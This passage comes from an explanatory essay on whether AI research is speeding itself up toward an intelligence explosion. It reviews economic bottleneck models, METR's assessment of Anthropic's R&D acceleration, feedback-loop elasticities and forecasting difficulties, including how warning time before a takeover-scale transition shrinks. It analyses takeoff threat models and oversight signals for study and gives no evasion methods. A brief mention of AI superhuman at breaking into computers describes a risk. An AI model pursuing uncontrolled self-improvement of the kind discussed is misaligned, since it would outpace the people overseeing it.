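Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At zero, extra output of one task can't make up for a shortage of another at all. At one or above, infinite productivity at any task makes total output infinite. The formula gives these results:

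| Share made infinitely productive | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent, because software accounts for only about 2 percent of the American economy. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, at a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

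They then simulate what happens as automation spreads to more tasks, including research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In their fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. So in this model weak links delay an explosion, but prevent it only if some tasks can never be automated. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them.

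Critics first dispute the value of σ. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and calculates that only values below about a third would block massive gains. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is just below that threshold, but it is for substitution between tasks, which is not quite the same thing, so the range doesn't refute them. Still, the table shows that a modest difference in σ can raise the gain from 2.7 times to a thousandfold.

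The estimate of a small gain from automating cognitive work also assumes that the amount of other work stays fixed. If everyone whose job AI took over could do the remaining work just as productively, output might rise by as much as 78 percent. Retraining accountants as electricians would take time, so the actual gain should fall between the two estimates.

The historical data are shaky too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines' productivity has improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's across private business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

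Others accept the model but expect tasks to be automated faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

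Slow economic growth doesn't guarantee slow progress in AI. A system could become superhuman at breaking into computers while builders and nurses worked much as before. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers forward, because producing something requires every link in the chain to hold, but breaking one link can do enormous damage.

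A takeoff in capability depends on AI research, where the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. More research labour can make up for scarce computing power in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounts for how large the leading models have become. Because the result depends on the version used, the data don't settle whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion.

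*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Whitfill and eight other economists, examines when AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. It also considers the possibility that AI earns money that pays for more chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the economists said that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats bottlenecks as proof that no takeoff is coming, though it is not a prediction that one will happen.

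### Naam's weak loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, accepted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI was already helping to improve itself. But he calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. In terms of Yudkowsky's k, the number of further improvements each improvement produces, this is between 0.1 and 0.2. The total effect of one improvement, counting itself, would then be about 1.1 to 1.25, which is useful but far from a chain reaction. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert similarly concludes that self-improvement is real but not a route to a fast takeoff.

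Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI. Its researchers each came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7 percent more for every doubling of AI use. He adds that Anthropic has reported needing more powerful AI just to maintain its pace.

However, the number of experiments may understate what AI contributed. If a company's chips are already busy, even a perfect AI can't run many more experiments, but it can help choose better ones, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. Naam's estimate is also far below Forethought's and Tadepalli's, which suggests that nobody can yet measure the strength of the loop to within a factor of five. Naam called his calibration tentative and asked for better data.

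### Insight that comes in sequence

An AI company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, so people often picture a takeoff as the work of millions of artificial researchers. Some sceptics reply that new insights have to come one after another, so adding copies can't make them come faster.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a long series of decisions. The AI can handle the routine ones, but a person has to settle those that its training doesn't cover. In simulations where 30 percent of decisions fall outside the training, a much better AI cuts the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. But doubling the size of the task still doubles the human effort. People also have to keep checking for errors, because if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a hundred-step task succeeds only 37 percent of the time. On this account, AI might fit a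 century of biology into five or ten years by speeding up the routine work, but not into five or ten months, because each discovery has to wait for the one before.

Liang lists the assumptions his conclusion depends on. He thinks the one most likely to fail is that AI doesn't learn while it works. If the share of decisions it can't handle shrank steadily during a task, human effort would grow far more slowly than the task. The model also excludes AI that sets its own goals, and it assumes that new ideas have to come from people, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

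Even if insights come strictly in sequence, a faster thinker can get through them sooner. Suppose a discovery needs ten ideas, each of which takes a month of thought and depends on the last. A thousand copies of the same thinker can't start on the second idea until one of them has had the first, but a single copy that thinks thirty times as fast can finish all ten in ten days. Forethought's scenario includes both more copies and faster ones, so the sequential dependence that sceptics point to would remove only part of the speedup. Experiments that take a fixed amount of time would slow down the fast thinker too.

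Naam returned to the subject in October with *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which found that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but adds less and less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. The obvious counterexample came a month earlier, when OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. That shows a swarm can solve an extremely hard problem, but without a comparison we can't tell how much a hundred agents would have achieved. Naam left open whether swarms can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that runaway progress might need.

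### Sceptics and the data of 2026

Some sceptical claims described the state of AI at the time and soon became outdated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) stated on November 30, 2025 that progress showed no acceleration. Its main chart shows training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling along a smooth line. El Louadi calculated these losses from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula, so the chart can't show any gains from better algorithms. OpenAI has since published its actual losses, which fell much faster from early 2026.

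El Louadi's second chart has a different flaw. It tracks yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and those gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100 percent. The chart shows them falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose nearly fivefold.

Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the past year as before, mostly because of AI. This undercuts the impression that progress wasn't speeding up, but it doesn't undercut Naam's calculation, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. The arithmetic of the hundred-day project doesn't depend on these data either.

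Salvaggio (2026) objected in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public, and had blacked out the evidence that METR found most useful. Those are good reasons to want the data released, but they don't show that the estimate is too high.

The critic Cindy Wu raised a more technical objection. An AI can improve a score by trial and error, but someone first has to turn a vague goal into a score that the AI can't cheat, and Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has some good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He added that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it turned out to work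 for almost everything. Patel and a student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else. The reply is persuasive for text prediction, but Wu's objection still applies where good performance is hard to define, as in running a company or judging which research question matters.

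### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, even if AI itself advances quickly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to adopt AI more slowly than software companies do, since mistakes in medicine or banking can kill or ruin people.

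The sceptics' best argument about the economy is that institutions such as hospitals are slow to adopt new technology. But an AI company can use its own model on the day training ends, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back a takeoff inside that company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In a joint statement in late 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen.

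On their view, forecasters should predict AI's capabilities and its adoption separately, extending each trend at its own pace. Someone in 1970 could have correctly predicted that computing power would grow 100-million-fold and still have been wrong by at least half a century if they concluded that most workers would soon be obsolete.

Steady trends can still produce enormous change. A time horizon that doubles every six months, without ever speeding up, grows a thousandfold in five years. The economist Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, said in September that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about explosions at all.

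The sceptics' forecast is easiest to test in the economy, but the data can rule out an early takeoff much sooner than a late one. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth should pass 6 percent a year by 2030, so forecasters will soon know whether that case is wrong. In their slow case, growth would look the same for 75 years whether AI will eventually do every task or weak links will continue to hold growth back.

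## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

The dispute over weak links may take decades to settle with economic statistics, but a feedback loop in AI research should be visible much sooner inside the companies doing the research. If one exists, their models should be improving faster than before because of AI rather than extra chips or staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal data to find out whether this was happening.

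### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. For the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased Anthropic models), computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

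They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the index on which Mythos Preview seemed to jump. Since October 2025, scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

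The result depends on how the analysts fit the data. Other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models. The analysts said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

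Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, could still explain the public models' scores. The unreleased internal models scored too well for that. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper slope afterwards. This also fits well, but the slope is then only 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. So the pace probably did change, though a jump may account for part of the 1.9-fold increase.

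### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. The analysts were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They were less sure about late 2025, when they thought other factors had probably contributed. AI could not yet, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

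Readers can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence the analysts had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the missing material: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In one interview, a researcher's preferred explanation for the speedup is redacted, and readers can see only that it was a factor other than AI. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

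METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that the analysts were wrong, but the public still has to take the 80 percent judgement on trust.

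Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, the company's public report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that AI could plausibly have caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

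The best rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. In this training, models learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Using only public data, the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the industry's best ECI scores also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. That change was in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the industry as a whole should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. It isn't moving that fast, and each company seems to have sped up about twofold only once.

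This would explain the timing, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. It doesn't explain why analysts who had seen the internal data attributed most of the pace in October 2026 to AI, but because of the redactions, we can't tell how they ruled out the alternative. A better training method could move Anthropic from one straight line to a steeper one, whereas if AI is causing the speedup, the line should keep getting steeper as AI improves.

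### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better software:

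effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Of the two, researchers can improve only software. Suppose chips and software have each supplied half of past progress. To double the pace of progress with the same growth in chips, software's contribution would have to triple, from ½ to 1½ times the original overall pace. If software had supplied two-thirds of past progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

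Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives

pace of software progress = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Ideas also get harder to find as research advances. In the past, adding staff and chips roughly made up for this. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, while the company hires no faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary gain would be about tenfold.

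A tenfold gain means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, including thinking and reading as well as programming. This helps more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed speedup. If the true speedup is 1.4, the figure for all developers, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast under the half-and-half assumption. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, that requires only about a threefold labour gain, compared with ninefold for a speedup of 2.

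Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to ten. The agreement is weak evidence, because people judge their own productivity badly. In an experiment in early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, even though they believed it was speeding them up. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He asked the company to state whether the survey mostly captured "vibes", and thought an outside group should conduct the interviews.

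Counting output doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write longer programs for the same job, or programs nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Even if every line were as useful as before, code is only part of research. If coding and the rest of research counted equally, and combined as labour and experiments do in Cotra's formula, eight times as much code would mean about 2.8 times as much research.

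### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a tenfold gain in labour doesn't show that the loop can keep accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and his co-authors published seven weeks before METR's assessment, shows how to test whether it can, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. If 1 percent more research effort made software 2 percent more efficient, the elasticity would be 2.

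Their main loop has three links. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of the three links. If the product is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one, and progress can keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. If it is below 1, each successive improvement is smaller.

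| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to software efficiency | 1 | Both roughly tripled each year |
| Software efficiency to AI capability | 6.5 | ECI points gained when computing power rises 2.7-fold |
| AI capability to research effort | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

The second estimate relies on an assumption, that making software twice as efficient helps as much as doubling the computing power. The third link is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and his co-authors calculate how strong it would need to be:

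1 × 6.5 × labour response > 1

The labour response therefore has to exceed about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. If a new model scores one point higher and research effort rises by 15 percent as a result, software becomes about 15 percent more efficient. That adds roughly one more point, and the cycle can repeat. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic's loop would have been self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

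To estimate the real response, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measured benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in between, Anthropic's staff had reported their fourfold gain. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Multiplying through gives a loop strength of about 0.56. The economists think even this is probably too high, because they don't believe the fourfold figure. But they expect the response to grow, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

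At a strength of 0.56, one improvement would lead to a total of about 2.3, counting itself, so a loop too weak to sustain itself could still eventually more than double the pace of software progress. METR's finding of a doubling is roughly what we would expect from this calibration, and doesn't by itself show that the loop's strength has passed 1. The finding fits less well with Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, unless something other than AI caused most of the speedup.

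The later reports from Anthropic's staff don't obviously raise the estimate of 9 percent per point. The staff's estimate of their own gain tripled between April and the autumn, from fourfold to twelvefold. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, which dprkay reads off METR's graph, Anthropic's scores would have risen by about 14 points in those six months. Tripling over 14 points is about 8 percent per point. This is a rough calculation from two unreliable surveys, and Anthropic's index is not identical to the public one. Still, the models also had to improve a lot to produce the twelvefold figure, which counts against citing it as a sign of runaway progress.

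The other links are uncertain too. The first estimate of 1 relies partly on data from 2024, before AI systems did much research. OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. The return on research inputs may have fallen since 2024 if those inputs are now growing faster than software efficiency, or risen if ideas have become easier to find.

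The strength of a feedback loop can also exceed 1 only briefly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up one part of model training until further gains there make little difference. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed on that chip. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, such as making programs run faster. It helps less with choosing a model's basic design, where testing an idea may take an expensive training run. Progress could therefore accelerate for several months and then slow to the pace of the work that AI can't do.

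### The fall in pretraining loss

Benchmark scores reflect the combined effect of everything a company does to a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The record gives the pretraining loss, which is lower when predictions are better, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but wanted the industry to have a common measure for deciding when to slow down.

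*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 is equivalent on average to choosing the next fragment of text from 2.7 equally likely options, and 0.76 to choosing from 2.1.

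In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They add that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

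AI may have had little to do with this. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and could train larger models in quick succession with chips it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace and the results arrived together.

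The published figures give this some support. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. At 0.022 a year, the same fall would have taken more than three and a half years. So OpenAI must have improved much more slowly after GPT-4 than before it, and comparing 2026 with an average that includes the slow years makes the acceleration look larger. Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which wouldn't make much sense if AI had already set one off in pretraining.

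It is also puzzling that the ECI shows nothing like a sevenfold change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR's researchers proposed on December 5. Models differ in how well they use extra output. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning at length before answering, whereas many benchmarks do. Two models could therefore differ greatly in loss but less in their final scores. METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports.

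Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If AI is speeding up that stage most, pretraining loss is the wrong measure of the speedup. And if OpenAI had merely repaired its pretraining, the repair would look most like an intelligence explosion on this measure.

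### Choosing better experiments

The case for a compute bottleneck depends on how much researchers learn from each experiment. If AI chose better experiments, researchers would learn more from the same chips. The potential savings are large, because in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development work.

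Anthropic has compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

A win rate doesn't measure how much computing power the better decisions save. If those decisions let a company learn twice as much from each experiment, the effect in Cotra's formula would be the same as doubling its computing power, which would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast. A gain of that size would weaken the argument that more AI labour must soon run into a shortage of chips.

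Models released in 2025 only matched people at this skill, so better decisions are unlikely to have caused a change of pace that began in October 2025. Models have improved since then, so it is more plausible that AI is helping to sustain the new pace.

Public tests are also becoming less informative about what happens inside the companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Once a model outperforms everyone in the comparison, its score becomes less useful for estimating how much further it could speed up research.

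### What the evidence changes

Before METR's assessment, it was reasonable to think that AI wrote a great deal of code at AI companies without making their models improve any faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes the assessment is correct and considers what it implies for each stage of the feedback loop. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and more likely to lead to an intelligence explosion.

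The first stage is the extra research labour a company gains when its models improve. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because Anthropic's scores had risen by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress and he would not have expected that to produce so much extra labour.

The second is how much that labour helps when computing power doesn't grow any faster. He has changed his mind only slightly on this. In the most extreme version of the compute bottleneck, extra labour barely helps unless growth in computing power accelerates too. If AI labour caused most of Anthropic's speedup, that version is wrong, because training compute kept growing at its old rate. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to show whether it would.

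Another remaining bottleneck is that some algorithms may be useful only in very large models, so researchers can discover them only as training runs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better software helps only up to the level that the available training compute can exploit. In that case, a company that automated all its research but stopped adding chips would soon stop making progress. Anthropic kept adding chips throughout, so its experience shows little about what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

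Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson gives this finding a little weight. METR was not confident in it, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

The last stage is how much models improve for a given amount of research. Davidson thinks this improvement is a bit larger than he had believed, because some of the speedup came from progress getting easier, not from AI doing more of the work.

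His reasoning implies that anyone who doubts AI labour caused the speedup still has to explain why models are improving faster. If hiring and computing power for experiments didn't accelerate, then each unit of research must have become more productive. That would strengthen the loop at its last stage instead of its first, and AI labour would get the same higher return when it arrived. Nostalgebraist's explanation partly avoids this problem. If reasoning training was one unusually good discovery, it raised the return on research for a while, but that is little evidence of the return on whatever researchers try next.

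Davidson doesn't find the evidence overwhelming and thinks it "could still go either way". Calculations like Cunningham's similarly suggest that the loop may well be strong enough to double the pace of progress but not to sustain itself. Even if it isn't self-sustaining, Davidson expects AI progress to become much faster once AI can do all the research.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing data they already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, how much computing power they used to train recent models, and what share of technical advances came from AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI systems that do research, and that figure is one way to estimate the unmeasured step in the feedback loop.

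Researchers could test the compute bottleneck directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human teams but cheaper with AI ones. The economists also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, computing power is not yet the main constraint.

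In METR's main fit, Anthropic's progress follows one straight line until October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards. The next year of scores should help explain the change, even without new data from the companies. If a single improvement in training methods caused it, the second line would stay straight, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep bending the line upwards even if chips and staff grew no faster than before.

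## What a fast transition does to forecasts of dates

During the first months of an upward bend, a growth curve looks much like one that isn't bending, but the two can reach the same level of capability years apart. To predict the date of a takeoff, a forecaster has to guess how sharply the curve will bend, using measurements that barely show the bend.

### How a small error becomes a large one

The growth equation behind the economic models of takeoff shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and that

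rate of change of A = k × A^p

where k is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 a year. If p is 1, capability triples every year. If p is above 1, capability after t years is

A = (1 − (p − 1) × k × t)^(−1/(p − 1))

and it becomes infinite when t reaches 1 ÷ ((p − 1) × k).

| p | After one year | After two years | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9 | 6.3 years | Never |
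| 1.1 | 3.2 | 12 | 4.5 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 18 | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | – | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |

After one year, the results for a p of 1.1 and a p of 1.2 differ by 8 percent, which could easily be measurement error. Their singularities, however, are four and a half years apart. A real feedback loop would not reach infinity, for the reasons Ord gives, but the time to a thousandfold gain also ranges from 1.8 to 6.3 years.

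A second year of data separates the slower cases fairly well. In the fastest case, the first year's figure already stands out, but only ten months remain by then.

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem with its own model. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's version, which assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, had AI taking over all the coding at a leading company in about 2029. The AI Futures Project reports that switching to a plain exponential and changing nothing else moved the date to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of the previous year or two brought it back to 2030. All three dates are compatible with much the same data.

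Today's level of capability is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart.

When AI improves quickly, a large uncertainty about the capability required can change the forecast date by only a few years. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether AI would need a time horizon of one month or a hundred years to replace a company's programmers. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from one month to a hundred years, a 1,200-fold increase, in less than three and a half years. At that rate, a forecaster often gains more from measuring the growth rate accurately than from arguing over the exact definition of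 human-level AI.

### How warning time shrinks

Suppose people agree to treat some event as a signal, such as AI doing all the programming at one company, and when it occurs, the transition is still two years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace stays the same, they have 24 months before the transition. At double the pace they have 12, and at five times the pace about five. If the pace has doubled by the time of the signal and then keeps doubling every six months, they have seven and a half months.

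People also need time to check the signal. METR took about three months from starting work at Anthropic to publishing its assessment. A three-month delay would leave 21 of the 24 months at the old pace but less than two of the five at the fastest pace. Choosing an earlier signal would help, but earlier signals are usually weaker, so people may take longer to accept them. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, more as financial traders do.

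A forecaster has no trend to extrapolate before a true discontinuity. If the jump depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the best available forecast may be a constant chance per year. At 5 percent a year, the jump has an even chance of happening within thirteen and a half years. After ten years without a jump, the median is still thirteen and a half years away, because forecasters have learned nothing from the wait about when the idea will come. With continuous growth, each new measurement should narrow the range of dates.

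### *AI 2027* and the longer dates that followed

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts more often than almost anyone, so its record shows how these difficulties affect real forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI replaces a company's best programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long that transition would take. It starts with a guess at how long people would need to make each improvement without AI's help or extra training compute, then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

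| Improvement needed | Time for people alone | AI speedup at the start | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best programmer to the best AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times | July 2027 |
| To far better than any AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | November 2027 |
| To far better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times | April 2028 |

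The forecast fits about 118 years of human research into 13 months. The 95-year figure is very uncertain, with an 80 percent range of 2.4 to a million years. The range for the date of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so a median of about a year still left a large chance of no quick takeoff.

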